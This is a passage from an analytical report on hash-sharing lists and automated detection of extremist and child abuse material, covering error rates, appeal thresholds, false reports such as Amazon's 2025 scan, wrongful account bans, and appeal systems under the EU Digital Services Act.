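In a June 2025 decision about symbols that extremist groups have adopted, the Oversight Board treated the system as an established safeguard and asked Meta to build something similar for cases where a banned symbol leads to many wrongful removals. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that the existing system already covers everything in its banks for dangerous organisations, including symbols. This publicly confirms coverage for one group of banks, but the Board's test in the cartoon case required public confirmation for all banks of violating content.

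Meta refused to publish error rates, arguing that banks are only one part of its enforcement and that later steps may correct earlier errors. The 210 successful appeals partly support this argument, but until the Board intervened, the later steps did not help people who hadn't appealed. Meta could publish separate figures for mistaken entries and for wrongful removals that remained after appeal. It has since launched a first version of a system for measuring the precision of its enforcement, and says it will share performance data with the Board as the system matures.

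### How many successful appeals should stop an entry

A circuit breaker needs a threshold, and a simple calculation shows that it can be low. Suppose that an item truly breaks the rules and that reviewers overturn its removal 5% of the time, by mistake or because of unusual circumstances. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the first five appeals all succeed is

0.05⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. Among a million correct entries with five appeals each, the rule would be expected to raise 0.3 false alarms.

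For an entry like the cartoon, where 210 of 215 appeals succeeded, the chance of five successes in a row is about

(210/215)⁵ ≈ 0.89.

Five straight successes are therefore almost three million times as likely for an entry like the cartoon as for a correct one. Even if only one entry in a thousand were mistaken, the odds that an entry with five such results was mistaken would be about 2,800 to 1, so there is no need to wait for 210 successes.

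The rule is too strict for images that reviewers find ambiguous. If reviewers restored a mistakenly listed image only half the time, the first five appeals would all succeed in 3% of cases. Requiring at least five successes in the first ten appeals would catch 62% of such entries. Assuming ten appeals for each entry, it would also raise about 64 false alarms per million correct entries, which a large company could recheck with little work.

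All these figures depend on the reviews being independent, which they may not be in practice. If reviewers misunderstood one correct entry in a thousand in the same way, and restored it every time, those errors would far outnumber the chance results in the calculation. The opposite problem arises when reviewers defend their own earlier decisions. In a recommendation listed in Meta's table, the Board asked the company to stop reviewers from handling appeals against their own decisions. Meta said in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

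A correct entry can also have a high overturn rate, for example when journalists keep posting a genuine propaganda video in news reports. The sensible response to the alarm is therefore to pause automatic removal and have someone review both the entry and the appeals before deciding whether to delete the entry.

### The same appeals at twenty companies

Meta's bank was internal, so all 215 appeals reached one company. Suppose instead that 20 companies use the same mistaken entry from a shared list, and none tells the others about its appeals. Users submit ten appeals a day in total across these companies, and nearly all succeed.

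| How the 215 appeals are distributed | Appeals at each company | Time until a company has five |
|---|---|---|
| All companies pool their results | 215 in a common count | Half a day |
| Evenly across 20 companies | 10 or 11 | About 10 days |
| Mostly at one large company | 158 | Less than a day |
| The remainder at 19 small companies | 3 | Never |

If the appeals are split evenly, each company eventually receives the five it needs to recognise the error. But by the time a typical company has five, about 100 users across the system have had to appeal, compared with five if the companies pooled their results. An alert set at 50 successful appeals would never trigger at any of the 20 companies, although together they receive more than 200.

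The uneven split is more realistic, because platforms differ so much in size. The large company discovers the problem within a day and stops removing the cartoon from its own service. The 19 small companies never reach five appeals. Three successful appeals out of three would still be unusual for a correct entry (about 1 in 8,000), so an attentive moderator might suspect a mistake. But an automatic rule that requires five appeals would not be triggered, and the small companies would go on removing the cartoon.

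Companies could pool this evidence without sharing anything about users. For each hash, a company would report how many appeals it had reviewed, how many removals it had reversed and why. The reason matters because companies have different rules. If one platform restores a video because it allows graphic news footage, that doesn't make the entry wrong. But if several platforms find that the video has no connection with the group named on its label, the entry is probably wrong. Reviewers at different companies are also less likely to make the same mistake than colleagues who follow one set of guidelines.

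Under the Board's recommendation on reassessing entries, Meta would pool appeal results internally. Neither the Board nor the Center for Democracy & Technology extended the idea to lists that several companies share. GIFCT members could share such results through its feedback function, but they rarely use it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed changes that would improve the evidence. It wanted Meta to tell users when a match with a bank had led to a removal, and to let them appeal the bank entry as well as the removal. It also wanted moderators to be able to challenge entries they believed were wrong. Each change would have helped with the cartoon, because a single user or moderator could then have questioned the entry directly.

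### Expiry dates for entries

Appeals reveal little about entries that match only a few posts, or whose affected users don't appeal. An expiry date would prompt someone to review these entries too. After a fixed period, an entry would stop triggering automatic action unless a person confirmed that it still belonged on the list.

The Oversight Board has recommended regular reviews of other Meta lists. It asked Meta to review, at least once a year, every account listed in "cross-check", a programme that gives posts by selected accounts an extra review before Meta removes them. Meta now automatically queues many of these accounts for re-evaluation before their enrolment expires. In its 2025 decision on extremist symbols, the Board asked Meta to audit its list of symbols periodically and remove those that no longer meet the criteria, partly because a symbol's meaning can change. At the end of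 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could do this.

Meta therefore already uses expiry dates on a list that protects accounts from wrongful removals. It is less clear whether entries also expire in the banks used to remove content. In its 2022 response, Meta wrote that it typically has "a set time period for removing content from banks", which varies by policy. This could mean that entries expire, or only that staff have a deadline for dealing with flagged entries.

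Reviewing old entries need not be very expensive. If moderators reviewed each of the roughly 408,000 distinct items in GIFCT's database every two years, they would review 204,000 a year. At one minute each, that would take 3,400 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Difficult items would take longer, and many entries no longer have an original file. For these, the first matching post after the expiry date could go to a moderator, who would then have a copy of the file and could see how somebody was using it.

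Expiry makes most sense for content whose status depends on context, such as propaganda and political images. It suits CSAM badly, because a known abuse image does not become acceptable with time and a routine review would make another person look at it. An expiry date would also have been too slow to help with the cartoon, which drew more than 200 appeals before anyone at Meta reviewed the entry.

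## Child abuse hash lists: human checking and AI-scale reporting

Shared lists are easiest to justify for child sexual abuse material. A photograph of a child being raped is illegal almost everywhere, whoever posts it, whereas a news programme may have good reason to show a propaganda video. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and has them taken down, records enough detail about each entry to compare it with the Interpol Baseline, a standard for material that is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries.

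The same files are also reported repeatedly. US companies must report abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were distinct. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Survivors quoted in NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) say they avoid company and cover their faces because they fear that a stranger who has seen the pictures will recognise them.

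### Who checks the entries

At the IWF, an assessor looks at every image or video and places it in one of three categories from British sentencing guidelines. Category A covers the most serious abuse, such as penetration or sadism, Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers the remaining indecent images. A separate team reviews the assessors' work. In 2025 the IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 of them to its hash list. The other 38% were items that staff rechecked to confirm the grading or add detail. The IWF doesn't say how often rechecking changed a grade.

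Age is the hardest thing for assessors to judge, because they often see close-ups, obscured pictures and older teenagers whose age they can't determine by eye. They can consult the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds information on victims whom police have identified. If police know that the person in a picture was 16, the assessor doesn't have to guess. The IWF asks for a web page's removal only when it is certain that the person is under 18, so some abuse images of older teenagers presumably stay online.

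NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before its hash goes on the list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

NCMEC also hosts lists that other organisations contribute to. Childhood's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* (2022), an entry in a directory of child protection tools, describes one list that combines entries from NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and another with entries from companies. A further list contains "exploitative" images, which are legal in the United States but show known victims. They include pictures associated with the abuse.

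For the industry list, each company decides what counts as abuse material. Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* says that human reviewers confirm what a classifier flags before a company reports it, and that the company can then share the hash. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, a Google employee looks at a suspect file and, if he judges it to be child pornography, may add its hash to Google's own repository. One person's judgement can be enough at Google, whereas NCMEC requires at least three reviews. By early 2025, Google had contributed 2,643,419 hashes to NCMEC's database, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

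Correction works much as it does at GIFCT. According to NCMEC's technical manual, members can record a negative vote on someone else's entry and give a reason, but can retract only their own entries.

### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC commissioned the first independent audit of a child abuse hash list. Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for large businesses, checked all 538,922 distinct files behind NCMEC's list at the time (325,885 videos and 213,037 images). Two moderators independently compared each file with the definition of child pornography in US federal law. The audit was possible because NCMEC still had the files, whereas GIFCT does not have the files behind its own list.

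The moderators found 59 exceptions, about 1 in 9,100:

| Reason for the exception | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime outside the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content, but child or adult unclear | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days.

Nine moderators completed almost 1.08 million reviews between October 16 and December 8, 2023, or about 3,000 per moderator each weekday. They spent 40% to 65% of their working week looking at content. Assuming eight-hour days, that left four to six seconds per file, and most of the files were videos. A few seconds are enough to recognise the abuse of a small child, but leave little time to judge whether somebody is 17 or 19.

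It's surprising that only two files raised a doubt about age, given how often the IWF's assessors meet such cases. NCMEC's three reviews may have kept doubtful files off the list. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already approved every file, which may have made them more willing to accept borderline ones. Concentrix doesn't mention mixing in harmless images as a test, which would have shown how reliably its moderators caught mistakes. It also did the work as a donation worth $300,000, on NCMEC's premises and with NCMEC's review system, though it says NCMEC gave no direction once the audit began. But even if the moderators missed nine errors out of ten, only about 1 file in 900 would be on the list by mistake. No published figure for any other shared list provides nearly as much assurance.

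That assurance covers only NCMEC's own list as it stood in late 2023. Concentrix did not examine the hashes that companies contribute, or anything NCMEC has added since. It checked the listed files but not the uploads that platforms had matched to them, so the audit contains no information about false matches.

Some companies may also act on entries that nobody has confirmed. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a Florida lawsuit over an automatic report to NCMEC that led to a customer's arrest. According to the lawsuit, the customer's picture plainly showed adults and matched an image that NCMEC had tagged "unconfirmed". Verizon denied that NCMEC tells it when an image is unconfirmed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The court held that such a match did not oblige a company to file a report, but the parties settled and the court vacated its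 ruling in February 2026.

### Amazon's million reports

Hash matching can produce a large number of false reports when the match threshold is loose. In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC as possible abuse material. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) wrote that people had since reviewed the reports and found 4,376 real cases. The other 99.60% were false, and Amazon retracted them.

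Amazon's tool compared files with a database of known abuse images of real children, rather than using a classifier to detect new material. But a spokesperson said the company had set an "over-inclusive threshold", as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The spokesperson gave no number for the threshold, and Amazon hasn't named the hashing algorithm.

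The false match rate may still have been low. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned at least two billion, at most about 1 in 1,800 harmless items produced a match. Known abuse images were much rarer, at most 1 in 450,000 items. False matches therefore far outnumbered correct ones, as they would with a classifier, and a cleaner list would not have prevented this.

The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does not noticeably harm a model, while a missed abuse image could be used to train it. But a report to NCMEC takes up the time of people who could be looking for a child, so it needs a stricter threshold or a human check. Amazon already had such a check in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which reported 21,437 images in 2025 after human reviewers had verified the hash matches.

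US law gives companies little reason to avoid mistaken reports. They don't have to search for abuse material, but they face heavy fines if they know of it and fail to report it. The law also protects them from most lawsuits over mistaken reports. Pfefferkorn argues that these rules encourage companies to report too much and leave NCMEC and the police to sort through the reports.

NCMEC could do nothing with Amazon's reports even before it learned that most were false. The reports included neither the file nor its hash, NCMEC said, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. They also lacked any indication of where Amazon had found the picture. NCMEC therefore couldn't check the match, ask a website to remove the image, or give the police a lead. In January 2026, Amazon said it did not have the details needed for an actionable report because of how it sourced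 the data. By April, however, it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and given them to NCMEC.

The reports also distorted the public debate about AI. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form because the scan was part of an AI project. In July 2025, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn points out that the misunderstanding lasted half a year and was repeated in a press release for a Senate bill. NCMEC says it learned about the false matches only in January 2026, about a week before Bloomberg's article appeared.

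Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The scan involved no user accounts, so the false reports did not lead to anyone losing an account or being visited by police, unlike other mistaken reports.

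### How many reports the police can use

Amazon was an extreme case, but other companies' reports had problems too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises complaints about eight companies that NCMEC sent the Senate in March 2026. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, and Discord reported adult pornography and gore. More than 90% of X.AI's reports originally lacked the user details that police need, and the company later resubmitted them.

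Germany has the best national figures. According to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), the federal criminal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them described a possible crime under German law. The remaining 48% can include material that German law treats differently from American law, as well as false matches and harmless family pictures, so they may not all be errors, although they are sometimes cited that way. The figure also doesn't separate hash matches from classifier flags or users' complaints.

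The German share has stayed fairly stable as the volume has grown. The BKA's yearly totals rose from 55,635 reports in 2020 to 180,287 in 2023. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, 89,336 of the 2023 reports, or about half, were criminally relevant. Police also depend on such reports for a considerable part of the crimes they solve in this area, according to the same paper.

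A much smaller number reached local investigators. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said the office had forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports can concern one suspect, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the police abandoned 90,000 relevant reports.

These percentages measure different things, and only Amazon's is an error rate for matching:

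| Reports | Share with the problem | What the problem is |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data scan, 2025 | 99.6% | The file was not abuse material |
| BKA, reports from NCMEC, 2024 | 48% | The content or conduct was not criminally relevant in Germany |
| NCMEC, all company reports, 2025 | More than 10% | NCMEC could not tell where the offence took place |
| Snapchat reports with police feedback, 2025 | More than 80% | Police could not act on the report |

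The German police receive reports that NCMEC has already linked to Germany, so the German count excludes reports with no location. Police may be more likely to comment on reports that wasted their time, which would skew the Snapchat figure.

AI can also produce reports that are correct but that police cannot use. Meta uses a classifier to predict when a user who claims to be an adult is really a child, and reports suspected exploitation on that basis. In its reply to the Senate, Meta (2026) acknowledged that its reports had not explained well enough why it believed the person was a minor, so police could not get a court's permission to request the account's records. Meta has since added an explanation of the technology and at least 30 messages from the conversation to such reports.

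Meta wrote that some of the overload came from a coding error at NCMEC, which had sent low-priority reports about obscene messages straight to the regional police units that investigate these crimes. Meta said correcting the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that those units received by about 45%. In August 2026 NCMEC told the Senate that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting.

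### AI-generated images and human reviewers

So far, automated detection has added far more reports than AI-generated images have. NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, and Amazon's retracted reports account for about 73% of them. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest. The largest identified group, more than 145,000 reports, concerned users who had put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt. More than 30,000 reports concerned attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. For another 133,000, NCMEC couldn't tell what role AI had played.

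NCMEC's staff labelled about 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in the same period. In 2025 alone, NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds. The true number of AI-generated files is probably higher, because realistic ones are easy to mistake for photographs and NCMEC sees only what somebody reports.

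If the number does multiply, reviewing each file three times will take much more staff time. At the pace of the Concentrix audit, a million new images, nearly twice what the IWF assessed in 2025, would take one person 1,000 working days, or between four and five years. Grading an image for the first time is also slower than confirming somebody else's decision. The hotlines that take reports from the public are already under strain. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* says that members of INHOPE, the hotlines' international network, processed nearly 4.8 million reports in 2025, 450% more than the year before, though it doesn't say how much of the increase involved AI-generated images.

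Hashing helps less with AI-generated material, because a person with an image generator can make a new picture each time. It would make sense for hotlines to prioritize listing AI-generated images that have already turned up more than once. Age is also harder to determine. Police records can show that a girl in a photograph was 16, but an invented person has no date of birth, so assessors can judge only by appearance. NCMEC keeps AI-generated material on separate lists, so a company can treat those matches differently.

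Neither the IWF nor NCMEC, the two big list-keepers, describes letting AI grade images for its list. The IWF says its assessors are "always grading with human eyes". NCMEC uses hash matching to recognise files its staff have already labelled, which frees analysts to look at new ones. Companies use classifiers to sort material at an earlier stage. INHOPE is automating some of its hotlines' work through NOTICE, a project Amazon helps to fund, which standardises the format of reports and doesn't judge images.

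Hotlines could use a classifier to set the order in which staff review files, with little risk of adding errors to the lists. A wrong score would delay a review, which can matter a great deal if a child is in danger, but it would not create a mistaken entry. Replacing one of NCMEC's three reviews with a classifier would be riskier, because young-looking adults are likely to mislead both the classifier and the remaining reviewers.

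American courts disagree about whether a company employee must view a matched file before police can open it without a warrant. Police generally don't need a warrant to repeat a search that a private company has already made. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that Google's automatic hash match counted as such a search, in line with two other federal appeals courts. The case note *CA11* lists three that have held the opposite. In the parts of the country those three courts cover, police will usually need a warrant to open a matched file that no employee has viewed.

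## People wrongly accused by AI detection, and their appeals

Nobody lost an account because of Amazon's false reports. In February 2021, however, Google reported two American fathers for child abuse and closed their accounts after each family had photographed a sick toddler for medical reasons. Kashmir Hill described both cases in the New York Times in August 2022.

### Photographs for a doctor

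The father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, had a son with a swollen groin. A nurse advised taking pictures before a video appointment. In TechSpot's retelling, Mark's wife took them with his Android phone and texted them to her iPhone so she could upload them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics.

An algorithm flagged the photographs, and Google moderators then decided that the images broke the company's rules, according to a later article by Hill quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google reported Mark without telling him. Its employees also looked through his whole collection of family photographs, according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

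Mark lost his email, his photos and his phone number, which Google also provided. The Independent reports that without the number he could not get into other accounts linked to it. Meanwhile the police served search warrants on Google and his internet provider. He found out in December 2021, about ten months after the photographs, when the police sent him a letter with copies of the warrants. An officer told him that "no crime occurred".

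Mark sent Google the police's conclusion, but the company still refused to restore his account, even after the New York Times asked about it. Police in Houston cleared the other father too. Hill has since confirmed that neither man recovered his account, though one retrieved some of the data Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back, but it took four months and an enquiry from the newspaper.

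The family had only just taken Mark's photographs, so no shared hash database could have contained them. EFF blames Google's AI and the human reviewers who failed to correct it. The mistake therefore seems to have begun with a classifier. The reviewer who confirmed it could see a child's genitals in the picture but probably not the nurse's request for it.

There is no public evidence that Google added the hashes of either family's photographs to its own repository. If it did, a copy in a grandparent's or doctor's Google account could have triggered another accusation.

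In a later case, Google detected real abuse material but drew the wrong conclusion about the user. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that app developer Mark Russo uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, and his report eventually led to its removal, but he stayed locked out for months. Either a hash match or a classifier could have detected the files.

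Hash matching can also lead to poorly supported accusations. According to LinkedIn figures cited by EFF, 75 accounts were reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021 because their files had matched known abuse material. Manual review confirmed such material in only 31 of them. The sample is small, and the figures don't show whether the other 44 were false matches, mistaken database entries or borderline images.

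### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, whose article *Angry, confused and worried about police* follows several cases.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May over an accusation of child exploitation. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and again found a violation. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, from both Instagram and Facebook. His Facebook account came back two days later, but he was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published his story.

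A 21-year-old in Texas, whom the article calls Lucia, lost her account for just over two weeks on the same charge. Meta never told her which post had caused it. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thought they looked a little younger. About seven hours after the BBC raised her case, Meta restored the account without an explanation.

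In June 2025, Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups. It denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram and would not discuss individual cases, but it frequently reversed bans after the BBC asked about them.

Meta gave no total for the accounts it restored. The number of signatures on the petition against the bans, over 36,000 by then, is a poor substitute because some signatories may have broken the rules and many wrongly banned people will never have seen the petition. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Even if 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 people would have been falsely accused.

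It isn't known whether a hash, a classifier or a person made the original mistakes. Lucia's guess about the bikini picture, if correct, suggests a classifier. In Ryan's case, a person apparently repeated the error. A mistaken entry on a shared list could cause a wave of bans, but nobody has produced evidence that one did. Meta didn't identify the offending posts, so users couldn't compare them to look for a common image.

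One decision often closed several accounts. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quoted by Denver7, describes Meta disabling a user's Facebook and Instagram accounts on the same day. In Los Angeles, a children's intensive-care nurse and her boyfriend both lost access to Instagram, according to a television report in the AI Incident Database, though the report doesn't establish that Meta had linked their accounts. Meta confirmed in a case before the Oversight Board that it closes other accounts it links to a banned user. An error can therefore spread between Meta's services without any shared list.

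### More AI, a lawsuit and the Oversight Board

Meta responded to the complaints by using more AI. It said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that AI had made it better at avoiding wrongful closures and also helped with some appeals. Meta (2026) then promised fewer mistakes from its new enforcement systems and began offering an AI assistant for account problems.

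*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the petition had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026. A Meta spokesman said the company's new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had made the five bans the New York Times asked about.

That may be an improvement, but Meta could still be banning more innocent people than before. If the 13% is a drop in mistakes per decision, making 15% more decisions would leave the total number of mistakes about the same (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1). An average across all rules is also weak evidence about the accuracy of child exploitation accusations, which do the most harm when they are wrong.

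Constantin describes one such accusation against Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. The detection system may have correctly identified material that Meta then wrongly attributed to Rodney.

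In October 2026, Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse the company of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. That pattern could come from bias, from coordinated reports by opponents, or from organised groups being better at getting attention when they lose an account. The known cases are not enough to decide between these explanations.

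Some users have taken legal action. The artist Emma Shapiro began a case against Meta over the deletion of her Instagram account, including the loss of her archive and audience (Dawson, 2026, *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*).

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a closed account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), which Meta had referred to it. The account's owner had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for acting too late, because nobody at the company reviewed the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew.

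More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms. Most came from users who said they did not understand why Meta had closed their own accounts, or that the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. The Board could not take up their cases because its charter doesn't let users appeal account closures. It treated the case it was reviewing as a pilot and issued principles instead of formal recommendations.

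The Oversight Board has since chosen a second case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced the case on December 2. Neither case involves a user who says they were wrongly banned for child exploitation.

### Why appeals fail

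When Meta wrongly closes an account for child exploitation, its notice may name a rule but not a post. Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026, learned only that it "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on Canadian news reports. Users who don't know which post was flagged can't explain that a picture was for a doctor, that the friend in it was 21, or that a hacker uploaded it.

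When a user appeals, the company may review the decision with the same model that made it. Given the same file and instructions, the model will usually produce much the same score. The Oversight Board calls such appeals ineffective. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritise human review of borderline cases. New information from the user could change even an automated result if the system takes it into account.

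Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer sees only the material the model classified. Moderators upheld the mistaken decisions about Mark and, apparently, Ryan, and a reviewer at Meta likewise upheld the removal of the Colombian police cartoon. The San Francisco police had more evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Google could have used that conclusion to correct its own, but it treated its review as final.

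It is hard to tell how much human review banned users get. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures. Ault, however, received her rejection within minutes, with a notice that she could not appeal again. A person could have rejected the appeal that quickly, but could hardly have examined her 20-year-old profile in that time.

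By this time the user may also have lost access to evidence that could support an appeal. An old message to a doctor, the original date of a photograph or a record of a strange login may be inside the closed account. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they couldn't download their content. In the Google case, the police could obtain Mark's data with a warrant, but Mark couldn't access it.

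Users often have no other recourse once the company rejects their appeal. Some people who submitted comments to the Board had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes email or chat support, but still got no useful help. Others said Meta closed their new accounts too, because banned users may not open them. Several people who recovered their accounts had a journalist contact Meta for them. News stories naturally include many such cases, but a remedy that depends on press attention cannot work for thousands of people.

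Even a successful appeal may correct only the company's own records. If the company has sent a report to NCMEC, restoring the account doesn't withdraw that report. Companies can retract reports, as Amazon did with its million mistaken ones, but the user may not know that a report exists. If the company has shared a signal with other companies, the user would have to find out which ones received it and appeal to each. In the Google and Meta cases, there is no evidence that another company acted on a shared signal.

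The Oversight Board proposes a programme through which platforms would share more information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The Board's own case supports the idea, since the man who had threatened the journalist continued to post on other companies' platforms. Platforms would share details of the threat, its source and its target, as well as good practice on telling real threats from rhetoric. The proposal doesn't mention how a company would withdraw a mistaken accusation or tell the accused person which platforms had received it.

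### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

Users in the European Union have stronger rights. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to run an internal complaints system. Platforms may not decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Act, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

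According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints, or about 50 million. One of the independent bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and its overturn rate was 59% where it could review the content. Most of those cases concerned posts that somebody wanted removed, so the separate rates are more informative:

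| Type of case | Decisions reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints to platforms in the EU | 165 million | 30% |
| Appeals Centre: posts the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre: posts the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Appeals Centre: suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

None of these percentages is the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to challenge. The 35% figure for suspended accounts is especially uncertain because platforms rarely supplied the content the Centre needed to judge those cases. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. If platforms are more willing to supply content when they are confident of their decision, the 35% figure is too low.

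The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. In some cases they argue that bans for repeated violations fall outside the dispute procedure, but the Centre rejects this argument. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these, or 72% of all its decisions. However, nobody has reviewed the ban in these cases, and the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

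The procedure can work when a platform cooperates. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out the decision. The Centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a case.

The Centre's limits matter more to the people in this section than its overturn rates, because it doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Someone in Mark's position would have to rely on Google's own complaints system, another dispute body that accepted such cases, or a court. The exclusion has practical reasons, since a platform can't simply email suspected abuse images to outside reviewers, but it leaves out the users who face the most serious accusations.

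### What a small number of appeals can show

A low appeal rate is weak evidence that a detection system is accurate, though companies sometimes cite it as such. For example, YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with reference files supplied by copyright holders, and a match can produce a claim on the new video. According to YouTube's copyright report, there were more than a billion claims between July and December 2023. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, but over 65% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

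Later figures are similar. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones, and again won more than 65% of disputes. Van der Sar's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026) reports that uploaders still won most disputes that year.

To estimate the share of claims that are wrong, one also needs to know how many wrongly claimed uploaders bother to dispute. Call that share d. If every win for an uploader means the claim was wrong, and uploaders win every justified dispute, then for automated claims in 2024

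share of wrong claims = (0.0054 × 0.65) / d ≈ 0.0035 / d.

The published numbers don't show how many affected uploaders dispute, so the share of wrong claims could be about 0.35% (if all of them do), 3.5% (if one in ten does) or about 18% (if one in fifty does).

The 65% isn't a precise measure of mistakes either. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire after 30 days. Some valid claims therefore count as losses because the claimant didn't reply in time. If the claimant rejects the dispute, YouTube counts it as a win for the claimant, even if an independent reviewer would have disagreed.

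Uploaders have good reasons not to dispute copyright claims. In 2024, copyright holders chose to earn advertising money from more than 90% of claimed videos, so a typical claim left the video online, and many uploaders may not have cared about the lost revenue. Someone who has lost 20 years of photographs has much more reason to appeal, but some people will be too ashamed to contest an accusation of child abuse, and others won't find a working appeal form.

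Appeal figures for account closures also have a problem that Content ID's don't. If a company reruns the same model on the same evidence, nearly all appeals will fail, and the low overturn rate will make the original decisions look accurate. A better test would be to randomly sample closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and give each to a reviewer who doesn't know the original decision and can see the surrounding messages and login history.

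## Lantern: sharing information about accounts

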